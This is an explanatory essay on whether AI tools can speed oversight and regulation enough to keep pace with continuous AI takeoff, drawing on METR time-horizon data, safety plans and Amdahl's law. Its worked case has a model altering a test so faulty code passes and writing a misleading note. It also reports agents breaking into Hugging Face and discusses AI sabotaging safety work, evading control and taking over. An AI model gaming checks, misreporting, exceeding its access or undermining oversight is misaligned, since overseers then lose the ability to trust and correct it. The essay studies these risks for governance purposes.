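# Whether AI-assisted oversight and governance could keep pace with continuous takeoff

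## Continuous takeoff and the institutions that would have to respond

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Researchers disagree about how long it would last, how smoothly AI would improve during it, and whether anyone could correct one dangerous development before the next arrived. One hopeful argument is that if AI improves step by step, the people who must respond to its dangers also get better AI at each step, and can use it to watch trends, draft policy and do safety research. How much this helps depends on how quickly the steps come and how many people have to act before a remedy is in place.

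In a continuous takeoff, each generation of systems is somewhat better than the last, without sudden jumps, so extending the trend roughly predicts what comes next. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats speed and continuity as separate properties, since rapid progress can be continuous if it follows a predictable pattern, and slow progress can be discontinuous if it comes in surprising breakthroughs.

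If some measure of capability doubled every month, its growth would be smooth and predictable, but a committee that met once a quarter would find an eightfold change at every meeting. After a year the measure would be 4,096 times its starting value. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of growth to the face of Mount Everest, which rises gradually from each millimetre to the next but is still too steep to ski. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

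Continuity does help developers prepare. As CeSIA explains, they can try out safety measures on weaker systems with more confidence that the measures will work on stronger ones, and can better predict when they'll need new ones. The speed of takeoff determines how much time they have to act on what they learn.

The older vocabulary did not distinguish how smooth a takeoff is from how long it lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, sorted takeoffs by duration alone. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduces his scale: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* recounts Bostrom's argument that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe, because humanity would have time to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem (how to make AI systems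 behave as intended). That argument depends on the takeoff lasting decades, so it doesn't apply to a perfectly smooth takeoff that lasts two years.

### Christiano's definition

Much of the later debate uses "slow" in a different sense, proposed in the 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his definition, under which world output will double over "a complete 4 year interval" before it doubles within a single year. Christiano expects the same order at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

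An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year. World output has grown about 3% a year in recent decades, which doubles it in a little over twenty years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore includes four years of growth at roughly six times that rate, followed by even faster growth. On Bostrom's scale it would probably count as moderate. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that readers will predictably take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is further away.

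Christiano expects a slow takeoff to cause upheaval, for the same reason he expects it to be slow. A worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a worse version of very powerful AI would already have almost as large an effect. He therefore expects a weaker system to push growth to perhaps 50% before any system can make the world economy double in a year, and he thinks the gap between the two is likely to be years rather than months. The most dangerous systems would then arrive after earlier ones had already transformed the world economically and militarily. He concedes that nuclear weapons are a big exception to this pattern. He also takes seriously the analogy with chimpanzees and humans, where a modest biological difference produced an enormous difference in power, but he considers it weak because evolution was not selecting for the abilities that made humans powerful.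 Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

World output is an awkward measure of takeoff, though. If AI made half of all goods vastly cheaper and left the other half almost untouched, measured output would be nearly the same whether the first half had become ten times cheaper or ten thousand times cheaper. A developer might also hold a dangerous model for months before it noticeably affected the economy. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano, speaking in a personal capacity, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months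 and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mother Jones calls the six-month scenario an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. But if it came true, it would happen before any four-year doubling of world output had finished, and economic statistics would have given no warning.

### Task horizon and doubling time

Measures of capability give earlier notice. The best known is the task horizon, the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on a set of tasks, using expert estimates where it has no reliable human times. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and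 fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human needs. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% horizon, and the stricter 80% horizon is shorter. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours.

In a January revision that enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for an early-2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a wide interval of 170 to 729 minutes for the latter. The doubling time, or how long the horizon takes to double, depends on where the trend line begins. The last column below is simple arithmetic from METR's newer figures.

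| Trend measured from | Doubling time, older task set | Doubling time, January 2026 task set | Growth per year at the newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (older estimates for models before 2023) | about 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | about 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 17 times |

The estimates therefore run from about three months to the "seven months" that METR first published in 2025. An institution that plans around the top row expects less than a fourfold change in a year, while one that plans around the bottom row expects a seventeenfold change. METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026, after it published these figures, and it says that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this task set.

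METR's time horizon trend appears robust to uncertainty about how long tasks take humans, but equal doublings may not represent equal progress. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for that uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Some of the rapid growth in the shorter range may therefore have required relatively little improvement in AI capability.

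A more damaging objection is that METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can be graded by a computer, may not reflect real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam used figures that companies published about their own research tasks to estimate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate includes his own adjustments. By his reading, METR's chart had reached about four hours by early 2026. He also argues that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied.

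OpenAI's own numbers are less gloomy at lower levels of reliability. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long. At that modest success rate, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, so progress even on this messy internal work at least matched the slowest of METR's trends. This comparison is rough because the mix of tasks may have changed over the period. Both claims can be true if agents are learning to attempt longer work much faster than they are becoming dependable at short work.

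It is also unclear whether growth will speed up or slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, interprets METR's data as growth of about ten times a year and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. In November, METR studied the developer Anthropic from the inside and found that progress there was accelerating. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on the company's index of benchmark scores, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Two weeks later, METR extended its public measurements to longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving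 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), growth remained exponential on some capabilities, but models were weaker at work that required judgement.

None of these series shows the clean break that a discontinuous takeoff would produce. They are consistent with continuous growth, but nobody can yet estimate its rate to within a factor of two.

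### Who responds

Developers' safety teams would be the first to respond, because they work with a model before anyone outside the company does. They test it, monitor its use and advise executives on whether to release it. At OpenAI, the documented working time that researchers devote to safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September 2026, and the growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. After an alarming incident, a company can evidently shift staff effort within months.

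Outside evaluators, including nonprofits such as METR and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, check what developers say about their own models. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the November study, but they worked on terms the company had accepted. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether the redactions affected its findings. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Mother Jones contrasts this arrangement with the independence the law requires of bank examiners.

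Among public authorities, regulators write detailed rules under powers they already have, and inspect and penalise companies. Legislatures grant those powers and pass new statutes. Heads of government can set priorities, issue orders within their authority and negotiate with companies or other states, or refuse to do so. According to The Indian Express, when Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him and President Trump disagreed.

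Their work divides into oversight and governance. Oversight means watching, testing and correcting AI systems and their developers. An engineer who reads a model's logs is doing oversight, and so is a METR researcher who goes through a company's internal test scores. Governance means the rules, institutions and decisions that direct how people develop and use AI, such as a state law that requires independent audits. Both are needed, because even good oversight doesn't give anyone the authority to stop a danger it finds, and regulators without oversight can't tell whether anyone obeys their rules.

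### From first sign to enforced rule

Suppose a developer is training a model to write software, and an automated monitor flags an entry in the logs. The model has altered a test so that faulty code appears to pass and written a misleading note for the engineer who will review the work.

First, a staff member has to open the monitor's flag, which waits among many false alarms. To confirm it, she reruns the task, finds that the behaviour recurs and rules out a bug in the monitor. Her colleagues look for the cause and check how widespread the behaviour is, because a problem confined to one training run needs a different remedy than one that appears across the company's models.

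The safety team takes its findings to the executives, who must decide whether to halt the run. They could halt it that afternoon, which makes this the quickest protection in the sequence. But the halt binds only their company, and only for as long as the executives keep to it. Meanwhile, competitors continue to use training methods that may produce the same behavior.

Before anyone else can act, the company has to disclose what it found. Its lawyers decide what it may share and with whom. An outside evaluator then needs access to the model and time to reproduce the result. Even a routine measurement of a model's task horizon usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, and investigating an unfamiliar behaviour would probably take longer. The evaluator may also ask other developers to run the same test, and they may decline.

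The finding now reaches a regulator, whose staff have to understand it, judge how serious it is and work out whether existing law covers it. If it does, the agency drafts a rule requiring developers to test for concealed failures before release, publishes the draft, takes comments from companies and the public, and revises the text. If the agency has no such power, a legislator has to sponsor a bill, committees have to hear evidence on it, and majorities have to pass it before the agency can start drafting. A head of government might shorten the process with an emergency order, or announce a voluntary agreement within days, though a company can leave a voluntary agreement when it becomes inconvenient.

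Once the rule is final, developers get time to build the tests, train staff to run them and change their release schedules. Response latency, the time from the first sign of a danger to a measure that takes effect, ends when the rule begins to protect people in practice, which may be well after it is signed. Inspectors still have to check that companies run the tests honestly, and a company that disputes a penalty can go to court. By then the model that set off the monitor may be several generations old, and a test designed around how that model hid failures may miss the methods its successors use.

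## The argument that gradual progress equips the responders

People spend most of the time between the altered test and the enforced rule reading, checking, drafting and negotiating. Language models can already help with much of this work, and in a continuous takeoff they get better at it with each generation. Optimists argue that this help grows along with the danger.

For that help to keep oversight and governance on pace, seven things have to be true:

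1. Order: AI that is useful for protection arrives before AI that is too dangerous to use.
2. Quality: the useful AI does monitoring and research well enough to make a difference.
3. Trust: people can rely on its output, either because it is honest or because they can check it.
4. Resources: enough AI labour goes to safety, and not just to building stronger AI.
5. Reach: public bodies get the tools too, and use them in time.
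6. Speed: the tools shorten the binding steps of a response, meaning the steps that set its total length.
7. Authority: people may rightfully act on what the tools produce.

Continuity supports the order premise most directly. If capability rises smoothly, AI will probably be a good research assistant for some time before it can threaten human control, whereas a leap from chatbot to superintelligence would skip that stage. Continuity gives much less support to the premises about resources, reach and authority, which depend on budgets, procurement and law.

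The number of premises that must hold also depends on who is responding. A developer can halt its own training run in an afternoon without outside approval, so the premises about order, quality, trust and resources might be enough. A government that wants to stop a company's model from causing harm needs all seven premises to hold.

### Police cars and crunch time

Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024, illustrates the idea with cars. Cars made carjackings and drive-by shootings possible, she told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, but the police got cars too. Computers brought hacking, and also the automated monitoring that catches hackers. She thinks people tend to imagine a new technology's dangers in detail and neglect the responses it would make possible.

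But Cotra thinks AI, unlike cars, might rapidly accelerate the invention of everything else. Her main concern is "crunch time", which begins when AI has automated, or almost automated, AI research at the leading companies. Progress expected to take ten or twenty years might then take one or two. She says that, by default, there might be about 12 months between the start of crunch time and a superintelligence nobody could control. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in November looks like an early move in this direction, although it falls well short of a decade's progress in a year.

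Her plan for crunch time is to redirect as much AI labour as possible from making stronger AI to protecting people from it. Each generation of AI systems would work out how to align and control the next. They would also patch holes in critical software before attackers found them, speed up defences against new diseases, and help people reach compromises. AI may be bad at some of these jobs when crunch time starts, since developers have trained it hardest on coding and similar work. But by definition it would be very good at AI research, so developers could use it to work on its own weaknesses and produce, for example, a model that is good at biodefence.

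Cotra says the plan can work only if there is a window, lasting at least six months or so even without a drastic slowdown, in which AI is very useful but not yet uncontrollable, and only if someone notices the window approaching. If AI went from ordinary to superintelligent within weeks of crossing some threshold, nobody would have time to respond. The plan would also fail if the first AI to automate AI research were brilliant at making its successors learn faster but useless for anything else. In either case the order premise would be false.

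She thinks a failure to commit enough resources to safety is more likely than either of these, or than alignment turning out to be extremely hard. Companies under pressure from competitors might never make the switch. She suggests that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very smart human workers might put only 100 of them on safety.

This approach is compatible with slowing down, and Cotra would prefer the transition to take ten or twenty years. She describes a scale for how much AI labour goes into further AI progress, from nearly all of it to none, which would be a pause. Companies could choose any point in between. During a pause, she would use the AI that already exists for protective work.

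In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the comparison with police cars. If AI enormously speeds up AI research, a company that is a few months ahead could end up with systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. People might then have to rely on Claude, Anthropic's model, to protect themselves from Claude. Police can choose among many carmakers, none of which is the criminal they are chasing. Even if its best system worked as claimed, a leading AI company could keep it to itself, or sell it to a government that had no independent way to check whose orders the system followed.

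### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the argument a more explicit structure under the name "AI for AI safety". The term covers any strategy that relies centrally on future AI labour to get better at the alignment problem, without assuming that humans must first make radical progress on it alone.

He starts from a simple picture of one developer. The developer has a capability frontier, which is the most capable AI it has built so far, and a safety range, which is how capable its AI can get before the developer can no longer handle it safely. Things go badly when the frontier moves outside the range. Three "security factors" help to prevent this:

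- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, and it widens the range.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be.
- Capability restraint is the ability to hold the frontier back when safety requires it.

AI labour can advance both capabilities and safety. In the capabilities feedback loop, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In the safety feedback loop, people with safe access to a capable system use it to strengthen the security factors, which lets them safely use a more capable system to strengthen those factors further. For example, if one generation of models learns to catch the kind of cheating in the altered test, developers can put the next generation to work on harder problems with less fear that it will fake its results. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the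 capabilities loop or to restrain it.

These two ways of winning can conflict. Carlsmith notes that a developer that relies heavily on holding capability back also gives up the more capable labour that the next turn of the safety loop would have used. It would have to make do with the systems it already has, though with more time to use them.

Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research is mostly comparative. AI will probably add an enormous amount of fast, skilled labour to capabilities research. If alignment research still has to wait for humans, the frontier will soon leave the safety range unless someone imposes a great deal of restraint. This is a strong reason to think safety work will need AI labour, but it isn't evidence that the labour will be good enough, and he accepts that automated alignment research might not work. He puts the burden of proof on strategies that do without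 it because he expects long global pauses to be very hard to achieve. He also thinks restraint will matter a great deal in any case.

He himself has worries about several of the premises. People might be unable to tell whether the AI's safety work is good, power-seeking systems might sabotage it, and any AI capable enough to help might be capable enough to take over. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI can help enormously without being able to disempower humanity, but he doubts it would last long. He also worries that useful abilities will arrive too late, or that companies will invest too little in using them.

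Cotra already sees something like the safety loop in the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which expect AI to take on more of the safety work as it improves. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is unusually open about its assumptions. It assumes that no fundamental barrier stops AI at human level. Since people struggle to supervise a system more capable than they are, the plan uses AI to help oversee AI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues also find it plausible that automated research will set off runaway growth, which would leave very little calendar time to notice and fix problems, so AI may have to do more of the safety research too.

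Shah and colleagues also assume approximate continuity, meaning that they expect no large jump in general capability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort rise fairly gradually. They place no limit on how fast progress might be in calendar time. Continuity lets them test their methods on each generation of AI systems and plan only for the next few steps in scale. Because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, they favour measures the company can apply quickly to its existing training process. They call technical solutions only half of the picture and leave governance to others, so their plan addresses order, quality and trust but offers little on reach or authority.

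### Hastening the useful tools

Better alignment research wouldn't help much in the altered-test case if competitors refused to run the same test. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, covers a wider range of uses and sorts the most promising tools into three clusters. The last column of the table below applies each cluster to the altered test.

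| Cluster | Examples | Possible use in the altered-test case |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic tools, which help people see what is coming | Forecasting, fact-checking, help with philosophical questions | Judging how serious the finding is and whether stronger models will behave the same way |
| Coordination tools, which help groups act together | Automated negotiation, treaty verification, monitoring that protects privacy | Getting rival developers to run the same test and showing that they did |
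| Risk-targeted tools, which address one danger | Automated safety research, stronger information security, screening for pandemic pathogens | Finding the cause and a training method that avoids it |

The authors expect the market to build many of these tools anyway, so they don't claim that anyone could bring one forward by decades. They think a speedup of a few weeks or months is realistic for the most commercially attractive applications, and perhaps years for neglected ones. During fast progress, a few months could be enough to reverse the order in which two abilities arrive. Suppose AI that can break into most hospital networks would arrive in June, and AI that can repair those networks in August. Speeding up the repair tool by three months would give it to defenders in May. The order premise would then depend partly on people's choices, which makes it easier to defend than a prediction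 about how AI will develop.

Forethought describes four ways to hasten a useful tool:

- Improve the data, by collecting good examples of the task and ways to grade performance on it. For a tool that helps people avoid serious mistakes, this might mean a large collection of past mistakes.
- Build scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it do a particular job. The next model may make this work obsolete, but a temporary boost could still be worth the effort if it came at a critical time.
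- Persuade companies and governments to spend computing power on protective applications.
- Remove obstacles that have nothing to do with the AI itself, such as a poor interface, a bad reputation, or an institution that isn't ready to adopt the tool.

Better data and scaffolding would mainly improve quality. Persuading people to spend computing power on safety addresses resources, and preparing institutions addresses reach. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that one group can usually do such work alone, whereas delaying a dangerous application often requires wide agreement. They think that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on this now, and that more than half could reasonably do so later.

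They also acknowledge that coordination tools could cause harm. A small clique could use them to take and keep power, and tools for making binding commitments could help someone extort others with credible threats. A treaty negotiated with AI's help might be effective even if the people bound by it never had a fair chance to refuse it, and better tools won't settle whether anyone had the authority to make it.

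### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, distrusts central authorities more than the others do. He proposes "d/acc" (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and don't give more power to those already in charge. In *d/acc* (2025) he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers get an update that lets them detect the new virus, medical facilities everywhere can make a vaccine from open-source instructions, and most people do nothing because air filters already protect them. About 60% of people put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. Together with the filters, this ends the outbreak in two months.

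Much of this protection would work without a government decision. An air filter, for example, removes a virus whether or not any official knows about it. Against dangers of this kind, Buterin's approach depends much less on reach and authority than a plan that relies on regulators. But installing the filters takes years and has to be done before the virus arrives. Cotra similarly argues that stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment take so long to build that people should start now rather than leave the work to AI in crunch time.

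Buterin says the objection he found most compelling came from the AI safety community. The objection is that there would be time to build all these defences if strong AI were fifty years away, but if it is three years away, with superintelligence three years after that, people also have to slow the dangerous technology down. His first answer is legal liability for users and for the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He suggests extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while doing catastrophic harm, so that they have a reason to secure their systems in advance.

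If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would support creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would run only if they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Nobody could authorise one machine without authorising all of them. He thinks a year of wartime effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

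The signatures depend on the kind of authority that the rest of Buterin's programme tries to avoid. Three international bodies would have to exist, agree on what counts as an emergency and have the right to switch off most of an industry. Governments would probably also want exemptions for their own armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

### Critics who reject the starting point

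Some critics deny that AI labour can do the central job at all. The best known is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for longer than most. Carlsmith quotes its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who held as of early 2024 that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human minds first, for example by uploading them to computers, and then have the smarter people work on the problem. Since this would take a long time, Carlsmith infers that it would probably require something like a sustained global pause.

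In "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (*Resources for Chapter 11*), the chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on the industry's alignment efforts, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people couldn't simply direct AI to solve the alignment problem. They think an AI at the level of an ordinary human researcher wouldn't be able to solve the alignment of superintelligence, and that one that surpassed human geniuses would be too dangerous to build or trust until someone had already solved it.

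One objection is that AI will never be both smart enough to help with alignment, the task that matters most, and safe enough to use. If so, responders can't count on useful AI arriving before dangerous AI, and they can't trust the help it gives. Whether the objection holds depends on whether alignment requires superhuman insight or could be solved by a huge amount of competent work that many ordinary researchers could do given enough time. Nobody has solved alignment either way, so the evidence is thin.

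*IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a critical response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that the book asserts an impossibility without much argument. It argues that there are many kinds of AI and many ways to establish what each can be trusted with, just as people trust one another in some settings and not in others. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that the systems that matter most for this strategy have intermediate abilities. They have to follow instructions safely, but they don't need goals that would remain good if a superintelligence pursued them to the limit, and he thinks this leaves much more room for error.

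MIRI's objection is also limited to making superintelligence safe, and it doesn't show that AI would be useless for forecasting, treaty verification or patching software. MIRI's plan seems to need a global pause, which would depend on verification, so supporters of the plan might have reason to want some of the tools on Forethought's list.

In *The Compendium*, a long statement of the case that AI could cause human extinction, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues argue that the plan of aligning each generation of AI with help from the last has "an ordering error", as Carlsmith quotes them, because people must achieve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively. They say the plan assumes that alignment gets solved at some point but doesn't explain how, beyond the hope that unaligned AI will help. This is mainly an objection to the trust premise. It would also rule out the order premise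 for any AI that had to be aligned already to be useful.

Their objection is strongest where nobody can check the work. If an AI proposes a fix for the altered test, engineers can apply it, run the model a thousand times and count how often it still cheats. A theory about a more capable model's goals is much harder to test, and a subtly wrong one might pass. The usual answer to Leahy's group is to treat the AI as untrustworthy and limit the damage it could do. Cotra is fairly optimistic that such control techniques can get useful work out of early systems, but she also notes that checking everything slows the work down, while not checking gives the AI the power to take over.

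Cotra argued that this difficulty extends beyond alignment research. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had suggested that alignment is perhaps the worst job to give an AI that may be working against you, and that countermeasures to new weapons look much easier. She replied that a misaligned AI that might one day want to threaten people with a bioweapon would have a reason to do bad work on biodefence, and one that hoped to escape suspicion would have a reason to give bad advice to the people trying to think clearly about it. If she is right, the AI tools that governments would use to watch trends and draft rules need as much scrutiny as those used in laboratories. Still, flaws in a draft statute are easier to spot than flaws in a theory of an AI's goals, because lawyers already know how to read statutes.

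John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that the categories in Carlsmith's essay describe the current debate about AI for AI safety, not the problems that future AI systems will actually pose. He accepted that people's objections cluster into bad evaluation, sabotage and dangerous capabilities, but said those clusters may mostly reflect social dynamics. He also questioned the three security factors, arguing that different developers have different frontiers and safety ranges, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that his work was at risk of leaning too heavily on the existing debate, and asked what substantive considerations it had missed. He said he had acknowledged the complication of many developers in an earlier essay in the series and had deliberately chosen the simpler picture.

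Wentworth doesn't deny any particular premise in those comments. He comes much closer in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, where he argues that training a model on human ratings of its answers rewards faults that people systematically overlook. The faults remain but become harder to see, so a catastrophic error could arrive without warning. This argument threatens the quality premise as it applies to monitoring. It also threatens a main benefit that Shah and colleagues expect from continuity, the chance to find flaws by testing each generation, because tests help only if they reveal the flaws. AI overseers might notice what people miss, but they could easily share those blind spots if developers trained them on the same kind of human ratings.

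Wentworth also asked who would carry out the risk evaluation, who would read it, how it would reach decision-makers, and why they would act on it. Carlsmith answered that his framework leaves this out because specifying it would add too much detail. That simplification is reasonable for a single developer, but for a government, Wentworth's questions are about reach, speed and authority. The main objections from MIRI and Leahy's group are about other issues. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that customers will want safe AI, especially as systems begin to act on their own, but that markets and other human institutions take time to adapt, and AI may develop too fast for them to make it safe by default.

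## What keeping pace means, with the arithmetic

The rule that follows from the altered test arrives late. Dividing the response latency, L, by the doubling time, D, gives the number of times AI capability doubles before the response takes effect. If a response takes 12 months and capability doubles every six, it doubles twice in that time, and the new rule applies to systems that score four times as high as the ones that prompted it.

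Responders keep pace if this lag doesn't grow. A government that is always six doublings late would meet this modest standard and might still act too late every time. A steady lag can also become more dangerous as capability rises. Four doublings take a task horizon from one hour to 16 hours, or from one week to 16 weeks, and the second jump probably allows much more harm before anyone acts.

The lag depends on D as much as on L, so uncertainty about D makes the lag uncertain too. During a two-year response, capability would increase about 13-fold on the slowest of METR's trends (3.7 doublings of 196 days each) and nearly 300-fold on the fastest (8.2 doublings of 89 days each).

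### Amdahl's law

AI tools would shorten some steps of a response and leave others alone. Suppose they make a share p of the work, measured by the time it used to take, s times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so:

new latency = L × ((1 − p) + p/s)

The lag doesn't grow as long as the bracket is no larger than the new doubling time divided by the old one. This condition doesn't depend on L, so a quick agency and a slow legislature need the same proportional speed-up to keep their lags from growing. If D stays constant, any speed-up shortens the lag, so steady exponential growth is the optimists' best case. Keeping pace is harder when D falls, because the bracket can't go below 1 − p however large s becomes.

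Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl (1967) made the argument without equations, in a paper defending single-processor computers. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed went on data "housekeeping", which apparently had to be done in sequence. He thought special-purpose designs might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would then limit the overall speedup to a factor of five to seven. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

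Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. In a note printed with a 2007 reissue of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel points out that on larger problems the sequential part can shrink to almost nothing, so many processors can be used very efficiently. A government could likewise use AI to study five dangers at once, or to write a better rule in the time it used to need for a mediocre one. Those gains would be worth having, but they wouldn't make the rule arrive any sooner.

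### A worked example

In a hypothetical response, officials need three months each to detect a danger, analyse it and draft a rule. They then consult for six months, wait six for authorisation and spend three on enforcement, for a total of 24 months. The table shows how three kinds of improvement change this total. "Done earlier" marks steps that officials finish before the danger appears.

| Step (months) | No AI help | First three steps ten times faster | Also, consultation and authorisation halved | Rules agreed in advance, detection and analysis ten times faster |
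|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Analyse | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Draft | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | done earlier |
| Consult | 6 | 6 | 3 | done earlier |
| Authorise | 6 | 6 | 3 | done earlier |
| Enforce | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | 24 | 15.9 | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| **Doublings if D is 4 months** | 6 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| **Doublings if D is 2 months** | 12 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

With a doubling time of four months, six doublings pass before the unaided response takes effect. AI that makes the first three steps ten times faster cuts the latency from 24 months to 15.9, or about four doublings. But if the doubling time D meanwhile falls to two months, nearly eight doublings pass, and the officials are further behind than they were without AI. In the formula, p is 9/24 and the bracket is 0.66, so the latency falls to 0.66 of its old value while the doubling time falls to 0.5 of its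 old value.

Better models wouldn't make the response fast enough. Even if AI did the first three steps instantly, the response would still take 15 months, or seven and a half doublings. Consultation, authorisation and enforcement limit how fast the response can be. Halving the consultation alone would save three months, while making detection ten times faster would save 2.7 months.

D may already have fallen by roughly this much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts the doubling time of task horizons at about four months, down from seven. At the old rate, an unaided 24-month response would have lagged by 3.4 doublings. At the new rate, it would lag by six, or by four if the first three steps were ten times faster. Speeding up those steps, which make up more than a third of the work, would therefore not quite offset the faster doubling.

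### What happened when programmers got faster

Software is a good test of this arithmetic because AI tools have spread further there than in most other work and its records time-stamp each step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. The measure of output was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them. The data covered 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

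Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and the company met its target in the tenth month. AI accounted for only part of the increase. The main estimate is that the tools multiplied pull requests per developer by about 1.5, excluding changes that affected everyone in the same month. Developers chose when to start using the tools, which could bias that estimate.

Reviewing didn't keep up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Pull requests that the company attributed to AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author.

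Amdahl's law treats the time taken by steps that AI doesn't speed up as fixed, but at this company those steps got slower. He and colleagues measured how long the slowest tenth of pull requests took from start to finish. Among those that received a substantive human review, the time rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. Faster coding had lengthened the queue for review. If faster drafting had the same effect in a legislature, and consultation and authorisation each took a fifth longer, the 15.9 months in the worked example would become 18.3, losing nearly a third of the time saved.

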